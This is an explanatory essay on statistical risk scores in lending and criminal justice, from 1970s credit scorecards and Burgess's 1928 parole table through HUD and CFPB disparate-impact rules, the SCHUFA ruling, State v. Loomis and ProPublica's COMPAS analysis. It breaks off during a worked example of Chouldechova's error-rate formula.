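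Scorecard makers, the best known of which was Fair Isaac in California, defended their formulas as more consistent than loan officers, who might treat the same applicant differently. They also argued that whenever the law removes an input that predicts repayment, the formula gets worse at telling good borrowers from bad, and lenders refuse more people who would have repaid. The credit researchers Gary Chandler and David Ewert argued in 1976 that even the ban on considering sex could lead lenders to refuse loans to women. Low income and part-time work were signs of risk in the population as a whole but not among women, so a formula that ignored sex would score some of them too low.

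Later evidence gave the scorecard makers considerable support. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) found that scores predicted risk within every major demographic group it studied, and that the inputs did not stand in for race or sex, though some partly stood in for age. But average scores differed widely between racial groups, which left open the question of disparate impact.

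In *Credit Scoring Systems* (1982), Noel Capon, a professor of marketing at Columbia University, rejected the statistical method behind credit scoring as "brute force empiricism". Developers took whatever facts they had about past borrowers and kept those that separated people who repaid from people who didn't, with no theory of why. A postcode, or even the first letter of a surname, could be used alongside a record of missed payments if it predicted repayment. Capon wanted lenders to use facts that help to explain repayment, such as an applicant's debts and past payments.

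Explaining why an input predicts repayment is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people can invent an explanation for almost any input. They can say, for example, that owning a home or living at one address for a long time shows "stability". The comparisons that Grove and Meehl collected also show that a formula can predict well without any theory. Even a fact that does explain repayment may reflect past exclusion, since someone whom banks have always refused has no payment record.

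Even so, accuracy does not answer Capon's objection, which concerns what a company may hold against a person. Like Chappelle's reply to the life insurers, it does not dispute the averages. The 27-year-old tenant, for example, has paid every bill on time and cannot change her age.

The sampling condition also has a technical weakness. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them. If it used to refuse most tenants, the few in its records are probably unusually reliable, and the developer has to guess how the rest would have behaved. A system can follow accepted statistical practice and still involve a good deal of this guesswork.

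### Three defences for algorithms

A 2013 rule from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out a three-step test for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages as well as rentals and sales. First, the plaintiff must show that a practice disproportionately burdens a protected group. The landlord or lender may then show that the practice serves a legitimate interest. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would also serve that interest. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Act allows disparate impact claims but warned that a statistical gap alone does not prove one.

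In August 2019 HUD proposed replacing its disparate-impact test and giving defendants three defences, any one of which would defeat a claim that a model had caused a disparity. HUD presented the defences as ways to show that the model was not the cause, and said that models can help extend credit to people whom lenders have underserved.

Under the inputs defence, a defendant would list the main factors in the model, show that none relied materially on "substitutes or close proxies" for a protected trait, and show that the model predicted credit risk or something similar. HUD expected defendants to break the model down and examine each factor separately. But inputs that look harmless individually can do harm in combination. Suppose a lender approves only people who have both held a job for two years and kept a bank account for five. In each of two groups of 100 applicants, 50 meet the job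 requirement and 50 meet the account requirement, so neither fact alone helps predict a person's group. In group A the same 50 people meet both requirements, while in group B nobody does. The lender therefore approves 50 people from group A and none from group B, even though an expert who checked the inputs one at a time would find no proxy.

Industry lawyers who liked the proposal also saw a problem with this defence. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Treatment of Models Under HUD's Proposed Disparate Impact Rule* (2019) called the treatment of models a step in the right direction, but pointed out that HUD had not defined a "close proxy".

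The vendor defence would protect a defendant who used a model as intended, if a recognised third party that "determines industry standards" had produced it and the defendant had not chosen its inputs or methods. This would make the familiar-method claim a legal rule, under which users need not answer for a model because everyone uses it. HUD reasonably argued that a small landlord may not know what goes into a purchased score, and that suing the vendor could fix the problem for the whole industry at once. But the vendor could reply that it had not denied anyone housing. If a standard model is biased, its popularity also makes the harm worse, because a rejected applicant will get the same score from other landlords. Regulation B was stricter in the 1970s, when it required lenders to validate purchased systems on their own borrowers.

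The outside-review defence would require a neutral expert to find that the model had no close proxies and was "empirically derived" and "a demonstrably and statistically sound algorithm". HUD took this wording almost exactly from the credit law of 1976, which used it to let lenders consider one additional input, age, under supervision. In the housing proposal, the same wording would help defendants defeat claims about race, disability and every other trait the Act covers.

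A lender who shows that its model predicts risk has completed only the second step of the three-step test. The plaintiff can still propose a model that predicts as well and excludes fewer people. The 2019 defences would have ended the case before that comparison. Upturn (2019), a research group that works on technology and civil rights, called them safe harbours resting on "vague or superficial criteria". It said that an investigator may need a model's design documents, training data, code and test results to judge its effects. The AI Now Institute and New York University's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law (2019) warned that algorithmic tools can deepen existing racial inequality.

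After receiving 45,758 comments, HUD (2020) dropped all three defences from the final rule. It concluded that they "would likely have been unnecessarily broad in their effect" and that it was too early to write rules for algorithms. The final rule instead let a defendant show that its predictions were accurate, for example by showing that borrowers from the protected group defaulted at least as often as similar borrowers outside it. HUD reasoned that if a lender had held the group to too strict a standard, the members it approved would default less often.

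This reasoning can fail. Suppose a model accepts members of group A with up to a 10% risk of default, but members of group B only up to 8%. Of the 100 borrowers accepted from group A, 90 have a 2% risk and ten have a 10% risk, for an average of 2.8%. Everyone accepted from group B has an 8% risk. The borrowers accepted from group B default more often, so the lender passes, even though it turns away people from group B who are no riskier than some it accepts from group A. Comparing only the borrowers nearest the cut-off would reveal the problem, and HUD's reference to similar borrowers might have let a court make that comparison.

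The credit bureaus' trade association, CDIA, was calmer about the rule. Its *HUD Issues Final Rule on Disparate Impact* (2020) concluded that, in practice, a plaintiff would ultimately have to show that a less discriminatory alternative could match the model's predictive ability. The rule never took effect, because a federal court in Massachusetts blocked it before its effective date of 26 October 2020 (HUD, 2021). Under President Biden, HUD returned to the 2013 test in a final rule of March 2023. An industry challenge to that rule failed in a district court in September 2023 and went to appeal.

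### Removing the test altogether

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they could and to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws that include it. Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) quotes the order's principle that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes". This is close to the equal-rule claim, and it covers any neutral rule, statistical or not. Trump's second administration did not revive the algorithm defences, but a lender no longer needs to prove a model sound if nobody can challenge the model's effects.

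In lending, the change came with the CFPB's final rule, published on 22 April 2026 with effect from 21 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. It removed the effects test from Regulation B and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule kept the statistical category, so Regulation B still controls how many points a scorecard may give a 66-year-old, but it no longer contains a test for a scorecard that rejects Black applicants at twice the rate of white ones without good reason. Deliberately choosing a proxy for race remains illegal.

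Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) praised the rule for its fidelity to the statute and its value to lenders as algorithmic underwriting spreads. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed traits, and it lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court relied on in the housing case. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* opposes the rule, citing 50 years of agreement among Congress, courts and regulators. The old text of Regulation B had also pointed to evidence in the legislative history that Congress wanted an effects test. The outcome in court is hard to predict because the statutory wording somewhat favours the bureau, while the history favours its opponents.

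On 29 October 2026, the civil rights organisation National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the rule, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Housing rules have changed more slowly. In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete its disparate-impact rules and leave the matter to the courts. HUD (2026) objected that the rules presumed discrimination "when any variance in outcomes exists among protected classes". That overstates the rules, since a plaintiff under the 2013 test must show that a particular practice caused the gap, and the defendant may then justify it. In August 2026 a HUD notice still described the January plan as a proposal, and also proposed removing similar rules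 for organisations that receive HUD money. In December 2025 the Justice Department had already removed its own version for federal grants, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

Deleting HUD's rules would not end disparate-impact claims in housing, because the 2015 Supreme Court decision interpreted the Fair Housing Act itself. *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (Kelly, 2026) advised housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects. Tenants and borrowers can still sue, although they have lost the support of a federal agency with investigators and money.

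Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and state officials have said its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending. Smith (2026) reported in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 promising to keep enforcing civil rights law in housing and credit.

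On 3 September, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block New Jersey's rule. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports its main complaint, that the safest way to avoid liability would be to consider race when granting loans, which federal law forbids. The conflict is real, but a lender can reduce it by using race only to test several equally accurate models and then choosing the one with the smallest gap between racial groups, so that no applicant's race affects their own score. Some opponents of disparate-impact liability would object to this too, because the lender still chooses its model with race in mind.

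### SCHUFA's score as a decision

European law instead approached scores through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. The obvious way to avoid the article is for one company to calculate the score and another to make the decision.

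A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. It told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the weights of the inputs as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions.

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice rejected the argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if the score counted only as preparation. The agency would then have no duty to explain it under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could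 not explain it because it did not know the formula.

HUD's vendor defence would have let a lender shift responsibility to the maker of the score, while SCHUFA said the lender was responsible. If both arguments succeeded, a refused applicant could hold neither to account. The ruling prevents this when the score effectively decides the application, but the agency can still fall outside Article 22 if the lender gives real weight to other evidence. In practice, much will depend on how honestly lenders describe their use of scores.

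Under the court's ruling, an agency whose score counts as a decision needs one of the article's exceptions and has to give applicants meaningful information about the logic involved. The court did not ban scoring or say that it was inaccurate. In February 2025, in a case about the Austrian arm of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the same court added that simply handing over a mathematical formula does not meet the duty to inform applicants.

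## Parole and sentencing tables before COMPAS

In 1933 Illinois began using a points table, much like a lender's scorecard, to help decide which prisoners to release on parole, which is conditional, supervised release before a sentence ends. Parole boards then largely determined how long prisoners served, and many people in Illinois thought theirs was corrupt. In 1926 prisoners killed a deputy warden during an escape. Police who searched the deputy warden's office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours (Stevenson and Cox, 2026, *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*). The governor appointed a commission of outside experts, including Ernest Burgess, a University of Chicago sociologist who sat in on a colleague's course to refresh his statistics.

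### Burgess's points table

For the commission's 1928 report, Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons, and noted 21 facts about each, such as offence, criminal record, work history, nationality and punishments in prison. He grouped the men into classes by each fact and worked out how often each class had violated parole. A man earned one point for every fact on which his class had violated less often than the average for his prison.

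Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, reprinted the results for the prison at Joliet, where the average violation rate was 28.4%.

| Points | Men | Violators (calculated from the rate) | Violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16–21 | 68 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 3 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 16 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 25 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 30 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 126 | 43.9% |
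| 5–6 | 85 | 57 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 19 | 76.0% |

An invented Joliet prisoner who did irregular work before his conviction would get one point for it, because men with irregular work records violated parole 24.3% of the time, which is below the average. If he earned 11 more points from the other 20 facts, his total of 12 would put him in a group of whom 15.1% violated. If a clerk had instead classed his work as "casual", a class with a violation rate of 30.3%, he would have 11 points and belong to a group of whom 22.7% violated. His estimated risk would rise by half because the clerk chose one vague word over another. A man with a regular work record would also get only one point for work, although his class violated only 12.2% of the time.

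One of the vaguer facts was "social type", whose classes included hobo, ne'er-do-well, drunkard, gangster, recent immigrant and farm boy. Vold objected that one man could be several of these at once. To see how much this mattered, he sorted 198 Minnesota prisoners into nine social types, then sorted them again later, and put only about half of them in the same class both times. A second investigator sorted 62 of the men and agreed with Vold's first choice for 41%. The agreement was better than chance, but the table's exact percentages rested partly on clerks' opinions of the men.

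Stevenson and Cox trace categories like these to eugenic criminology, the belief that inborn defects cause much crime and that society should confine the people who have them. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, although most of his research was about social conditions. In 1931 his former assistant Clark Tibbitts built a table for another Illinois prison, and being Black counted against a prisoner in it. Stevenson and Cox accept that bad origins do not automatically discredit the risk scores courts use today.

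The Joliet table was much better at identifying men who would succeed on parole than men who would violate it. Of the 208 men with 14 points or more, only four violated parole. But about 285 of the 1,000 men violated, so predicting success for everyone would produce about 285 errors. Predicting failure only for the 110 men with six points or fewer would be right for about 76 of them and wrong for about 34, which would reduce the total by 15%, to about 243. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reported an average improvement of 16% across 22 published tables. In 1934 the Illinois prison actuary Ferris Laune collected inmates' hunches about which of their fellow prisoners would succeed. By 1950 researchers could check 110 of these cases, and found the hunches slightly less accurate than Burgess's method. This is consistent with the modest advantage for formulas in the studies that followed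 Meehl.

*Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936), an address to prison officials, defended parole against Chicago newspapers that ran editorials with titles like "Sloppy Parole". Burgess said he knew no way to calm the public after a dramatic crime except "by the appeal to statistics". But he warned parole boards not to use prediction tables "too mechanically", and he wanted parole officers to see the predictions so they could prevent the failures.

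Burgess reported that violations at one prison had fallen 18.8% below what the table predicted, even after he allowed for the parole board's preference for good risks. He credited the prediction method, better supervision and more efficient criminal justice generally. But an outdated table would produce the same figures, and outdated tables did later become a real problem. Schuessler describes two studies of Illinois parolees from 1936 onwards which found that the state's newer table, built on cases from 1925 to 1935, overstated their risk. A prisoner could therefore stay locked up because men released a decade earlier, in harder times, had failed on parole.

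### The Salient Factor Score

For decades Illinois was the only state to use such a table. The federal government followed in the early 1970s, when parole boards were again being criticised, this time mainly for arbitrary decisions. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the law professor Kenneth Culp Davis had faulted the federal board for deciding cases without clear rules or published reasons.

Hoffman and Beck (1974), in *Parole Decision-Making*, described the instrument that the board's own researchers built in response. They studied 902 people released from federal prisons in early 1970, followed each for two years, and settled on nine facts that predicted success. A prisoner could earn up to two points for having few prior convictions and up to two for few prior incarcerations. The other seven facts were worth one point each:

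- a first commitment at 18 or older
- a current offence that did not involve car theft
- no earlier failure on parole
- no history of dependence on hard drugs
- a high-school education or its equivalent
- six months of work or study in the last two years before prison
- a plan to live with a spouse or children

Hoffman and Beck kept Burgess's method of simply adding up points because more elaborate formulas had predicted no better on new cases, and because hearing examiners would make fewer mistakes with it.

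The board sorted the scores into four risk bands and combined these bands with six levels of offence severity. Each of the 24 combinations had a customary range of time to serve. Examiners who wanted to go outside the range had to explain why and get a colleague's approval. They could also override a score they thought badly wrong, if they gave written reasons.

This fits Porter's thesis that officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust them. But along with the score, the board adopted explicit ranges and a duty to give reasons, which would have made its decisions less arbitrary even if it had sorted prisoners by offence alone. The numbers also did not win lasting trust. Congress required parole guidelines by law in 1976, then abolished parole for future federal offenders in 1984. The sentencing guidelines that replaced parole gave judges a similar grid, with offence seriousness on one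 axis and criminal history on the other.

### What the score left out

The board's researchers, Hoffman and Beck, wrote that the nine facts combined statistical findings with their own judgement, and did not claim that they were value-free. Arrests that had not led to a conviction helped to predict failure, but the researchers left them out because using them to decide an individual's release raised ethical problems.

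Later revisions also removed education and living arrangements from the score in 1977 and employment in 1981. These changes made scoring more reliable and less dependent on a prisoner's social position. Under the 1974 version, a married man who had finished school could expect an earlier release than a single man who had dropped out, even if their crimes and records were identical. By the time the board's successor, the U.S. Parole Commission (2002), amended its rules again, the score consisted of six items of criminal history.

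Someone who makes the accuracy claim could object that the discarded facts helped predict outcomes. In the 1970 sample, 82.5% of people who planned to live with a spouse or children succeeded, against 62.9% of everyone else. The gap for drug use, which the score kept, was smaller. Leaving facts out lost some information about each prisoner, but later validation studies found that the shorter score still separated good risks from bad.

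The revisions had a less obvious drawback for prisoners. Under the 1974 version, a man could earn a point by passing a high-school equivalency exam in prison or by repairing a marriage. Once the revisions removed those items, the score depended entirely on his past, and nothing he did in prison could improve it. The guidelines still allowed an earlier release date for outstanding work in prison programmes.

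### From judging people to managing groups

In *The New Penology* (1992), the legal scholars Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon argued that the purpose of criminal justice was changing. They thought that prison and parole officials, who had once asked what an offender deserved or what might reform him, increasingly sorted offenders into groups by risk and tried to manage each group efficiently. They later called this actuarial justice. The method spread beyond parole boards. A report for the U.S. Sentencing Commission by Maxfield, Harer and colleagues lists the federal courts' Risk Prediction Index and Britain's Offender Group Reconviction Scale as other government examples.

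Hoffman and Beck's defence of the Salient Factor Score supports this diagnosis. They compared the score to a forecast of a 60% chance of rain, which is a statement about similar days, and argued that across thousands of cases "the fairest policy" is the one with the fewest errors. Yet in their validation samples, 55.4% of people in the worst risk band succeeded after release. Taken literally, the fewest-errors rule would have meant releasing people in every band, because a majority succeeded in each. The board instead kept people in the worst band longer, so it must have considered a wrong release worse than a needless year in prison, a judgement that may be reasonable but does not come from the statistics.

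Feeley and Simon's account of the older system is less convincing. An examiner who claims to judge a prisoner as an individual is also comparing him with others, usually from memory, and the prisoner cannot check the comparison. Burgess was grouping prisoners in 1928, when reforming them was still the official aim. Stevenson and Cox go further, arguing that early parole was itself a way to separate reformable prisoners from those supposedly beyond reform.

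*Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018) points out that American imprisonment rose sharply after the 1970s, as standardised decisions replaced individual treatment. The timing is weak evidence that risk scores caused the rise, because Illinois had used its parole tables for some 40 years by then and legislatures were also lengthening sentences.

### When targeting the riskier group backfires

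In *Against Prediction* (2007), the law professor Bernard Harcourt argued that using predictions to concentrate police on a group that offends more may not reduce crime, contrary to what most people assume. The effect depends on how strongly each group responds to enforcement. If the group that offends more is also harder to deter, concentrating on it can increase total crime.

Suppose a city has two groups of 10,000 people each, and police can make 1,000 random checks a month. When they divide the checks equally, 800 people in group A and 400 in group B each commit one offence a month. Police then move 300 checks from B to A. If every 100 checks deter ten offences in group A but 30 in group B, the move prevents 30 offences in A and allows 90 more in B, so total crime rises by 60. If the two deterrence rates are swapped, total crime falls by 60.

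| Checks on A and B | Offences by A | Offences by B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 and 500 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 800 and 200, A harder to deter | 770 | 490 | 1,260 |
| 800 and 200, B harder to deter | 710 | 430 | 1,140 |

Harcourt also described a "ratchet effect" on criminal records. When police check both groups equally, they catch about 40 offenders from group A and 20 from B, so A accounts for 67% of arrests, the same as its share of offences. After police move checks to A, as in the table's second row, they catch about 62 offenders from A and ten from B. A now accounts for 86% of arrests but 61% of offences. Anyone who fits a new risk score to those arrests will overestimate the difference between the groups, and police who rely on it may move even more checks to A.

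The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion about total crime depends on whether people in high-offending groups are harder to deter, which researchers have rarely measured. Harcourt gave reasons to suspect that they are, since they may have fewer lawful ways to earn a living. That is plausible, but the opposite is also plausible in some places and for some crimes. The ratchet argument does not depend on this assumption, because police find more offenders wherever they look more, and it applies directly to a score made up of criminal history.

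Parole also differs from police checks because holding a high-risk prisoner longer prevents some crime while he is locked up, however he responds to deterrence. But Barabas and colleagues cite evidence that imprisonment weakens family ties and job prospects and can make later offending more likely. A long stay may therefore contribute to the parole failure that was predicted.

### Scores that shorten sentences or choose help

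Some researchers credit risk scores with keeping people out of prison. In 1994 Virginia's legislature abolished parole and asked for a tool to identify the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent property and drug offenders heading to prison, so that judges could give them other sentences. Brian Ostrom and colleagues at the National Center for State Courts evaluated the pilot in 2002 and concluded that it had diverted offenders from prison and saved the state money.

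Later evidence on Virginia was less encouraging. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores but longer ones to people with high scores, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The legislature had intended the tool for leniency, but judges also learned from it which defendants were not low-risk.

Barabas and colleagues argue that a parole board can use a purely predictive score to decide whom not to release, but that such a score offers little guidance on how to lower anyone's risk. They propose instead using statistical models to suggest possible causes of reoffending, then testing remedies, preferably in randomised trials. The Salient Factor Score's employment item shows why remedies need testing. In the 1970 sample, 72.2% of people with a recent work history succeeded, against 60.9% of those without one.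 This doesn't establish that finding someone a job would keep him out of prison, because people who hold jobs may differ in other ways. To find out, an agency could offer job placement to a random half of the people it releases and compare the two halves.

They also warn that a model can lead officials to treat a symptom rather than its cause. Heavy policing of a neighbourhood can cause both resentment of the police and more arrests. Resentment would then predict arrest, but therapy for resentment would not reduce the policing or the arrests.

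The proposal cannot replace prediction entirely, because trials take years and a parole board has to decide the case in front of it now. But it does change what an input is used for. The Commission stopped counting unemployment because a prisoner could serve longer for lacking a work history. An agency choosing whom to help has good reason to ask about work again, provided that nobody uses the answer to delay the prisoner's release.

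## The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is the best-known risk score in American courts. Northpointe, a private company that now trades as equivant and is part of the Canadian software group Constellation, first developed it in 1998. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 news investigation that made COMPAS famous, reported that the core scores draw on 137 questions, which defendants answer themselves or staff answer from criminal records. The company treats the weights as a trade secret, so defendants can't calculate their own scores, unlike federal prisoners in the 1970s, who could add up their Salient Factor Scores because the parole board published the items and points.

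Northpointe described the general form of its violence score in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a manual for prison and probation staff. The software multiplies five measures by weights and adds up the results: the person's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, record of breaking the terms of supervision, and problems with work and education. The manual does not give the weights. The software then ranks the total against a comparison group and reports a number from 1 to 10. A score of 4 means that about 60% of the comparison group look riskier. The score is a rank, not a probability, and it depends partly on which comparison group the agency chose.

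Northpointe's own example is a man of 51 with five past arrests for assault, domestic violence and other violent or weapons offences. He was first arrested at 33, and his violence score is 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his score would be 8. The statistics may well support this, since young people do reoffend more. But judges often treat youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they think young people are less to blame, whereas youth raises a score that only predicts reoffending.

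### How the makers described it

In the manual, Northpointe told staff that "objective statistical assessments are, in fact, superior to human judgment", citing a review by Grove, Zald and colleagues. That review covered formulas in general and is not evidence about COMPAS in particular. The company also presented its method as familiar, comparing its scores to those car insurers use to set premiums.

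Later marketing for COMPAS went further. On *Risk/Needs Assessments*, a web page meant to correct "myths", the company equivant says that such tools give judges "outputs based on objective facts" and that no calculation in COMPAS uses race. Other developers have promoted the size of their data. *Compounding Injustice* (Laufer, 2019) recounts that the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment, a rival score for pretrial decisions, advertised 750,000 cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions.

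Leaving out race makes it harder to accuse a tool of disparate treatment, but arrests, jobs and schooling can all be proxies for race. The *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, by the technology coalition Partnership on AI, calls it "a serious misunderstanding" to think that tools are neutral simply because they are based on data.

Elsewhere, Northpointe's manual makes much more modest claims. It says that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, and that staff should expect to disagree with a score in about 10% of cases and override it. A judge who reads only the bar chart attached to a defendant's file would not see these cautions.

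### State v. Loomis

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis as the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the COMPAS score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. Loomis received six years in prison and five more under supervision.

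Loomis appealed on three grounds. He argued that the secret formula stopped him from checking that the court had sentenced him on accurate information, that using the score meant judging him by the behaviour of a group, and that the score took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments without a dissent.

On secrecy, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley reasoned that Loomis could check what went into the score even if he couldn't check the calculation. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including his 12 previous arrests, and he had the same copy as the judge. This answers only half of his complaint, because a defendant can have a wrong answer corrected but can't find out whether Northpointe gave too much weight to a correct one, an error that would affect everyone with that answer.

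Bradley accepted that, because COMPAS relies on group data, a sentence based mainly on its score might violate a defendant's right to individual treatment. She thought that a score considered alongside other evidence gave the judge more information. Her best argument was that the alternative was intuition, which judges and prison staff have long used to make such decisions without any tested evidence.

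The ruling on sex is the weakest part of the decision. The state's lawyers said that COMPAS compared men with men and women with women, while Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor. Neither side could prove its version, because the formula was secret. The court still approved the use of sex in sentencing, reasoning that leaving it out would make the scores less accurate for both men and women. In *Manhart*, the water department had also used accurate averages for men and women to justify larger deductions from women's pay, and it lost. The legal question was different there, because *Manhart* was decided under an employment statute, while Loomis relied on due process and did not bring a separate equal protection claim.

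### Whether warnings amount to oversight

The court did set limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must list these limits and carry five warnings:

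- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold the weights and the method.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- The comparison group is national, nobody has yet validated the tool for Wisconsin, and any such tool needs regular monitoring and updating.
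- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

These warnings are accurate, and a defence lawyer can quote them. But oversight normally means that somebody can examine a system and order changes to it, and the ruling did not give anyone that responsibility. It did not require the state to validate COMPAS in Wisconsin, or require Northpointe to show its formula to an expert under seal. A judge who learns that the score may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders does not learn by how much, so she can't correct for it and can only ignore the score or trust it a little less.

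The limits are also hard to apply. A judge may use the score when considering whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community but not when deciding whether to imprison him, although for someone in Loomis's position these are nearly the same question.

The court also did not enforce the warnings in the case before it. It acknowledged that the trial judge had not known of them, but upheld the sentence because the judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. An appeal court can rarely test such a statement. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, concurring, added that judges may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it, a distinction that depends entirely on the judge's own thinking.

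Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who also concurred, wanted judges to explain on the record the strengths and weaknesses of any tool they used. That would have been closer to oversight, because a higher court could review the explanation. She acknowledged that her own court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers, but they had also turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief explaining it.

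The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) pointed out that the developer had said he did not design COMPAS for sentencing. Legal critics were harsher. The full title of *Algorithmic Injustice* charges that the court "Failed to Protect Due Process Rights". The company advertised the ruling as an endorsement, under the headline *Wisconsin vs. Loomis: Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing*.

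### Error rates in Broward County

Two months before the Loomis ruling, ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues. It opened with Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and dropped them when a woman ran after the pair. COMPAS rated Borden high risk and gave a low score to a 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted goods of similar value and had already served time for armed robbery. Two years later, he was back in prison for a new theft and she had no new charges.

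ProPublica's reporters also tested the score on a large sample, using a method described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The sheriff's office released scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people. The reporters kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new arrest within two years. They had enough follow-up data for 7,214 people. They counted scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and anything above as higher risk.

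| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with no new arrest, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

The third and fourth rows made the headlines. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk rating from COMPAS. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, the ratio was about three to one.

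Northpointe replied in July 2016 that the reporters had used the wrong test. Its researchers argued that the right test was whether a given score meant the same chance of reoffending regardless of the defendant's race, and that COMPAS did well on it. ProPublica's own figures, in the last row of the table, broadly support this.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had misapplied its two-year cut-off, which left too many reoffenders in the sample. Correcting the error lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also changes the last row of the table, but hardly affects the error rates in the rows that made the headlines.

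Another of ProPublica's findings is less secure. The reporters calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same sex and similar age, with similar records and later behaviour. They had to guess how COMPAS uses age, because Northpointe would not tell them. If they guessed wrong, part of that 45% could be an effect of age. Northpointe's secrecy made it harder to prove or disprove that the score was biased.

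### Why both sides could be right

The error rates and the meaning of a score are tied together by arithmetic. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that reoffends. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score rates higher risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it rates low risk. ProPublica's complaint was about these two. Northpointe's defence was about the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people rated higher risk who do reoffend. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the formula that connects them in 2017:

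FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly rates pN × (1 − FNR) of them as higher-risk. These correct ratings make up a share PPV of all higher-risk ratings, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones for each correct one. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct ratings gives the number of people wrongly rated higher-risk, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

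In a hypothetical example, a score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 50% of people reoffend, compared with 40% in the second.

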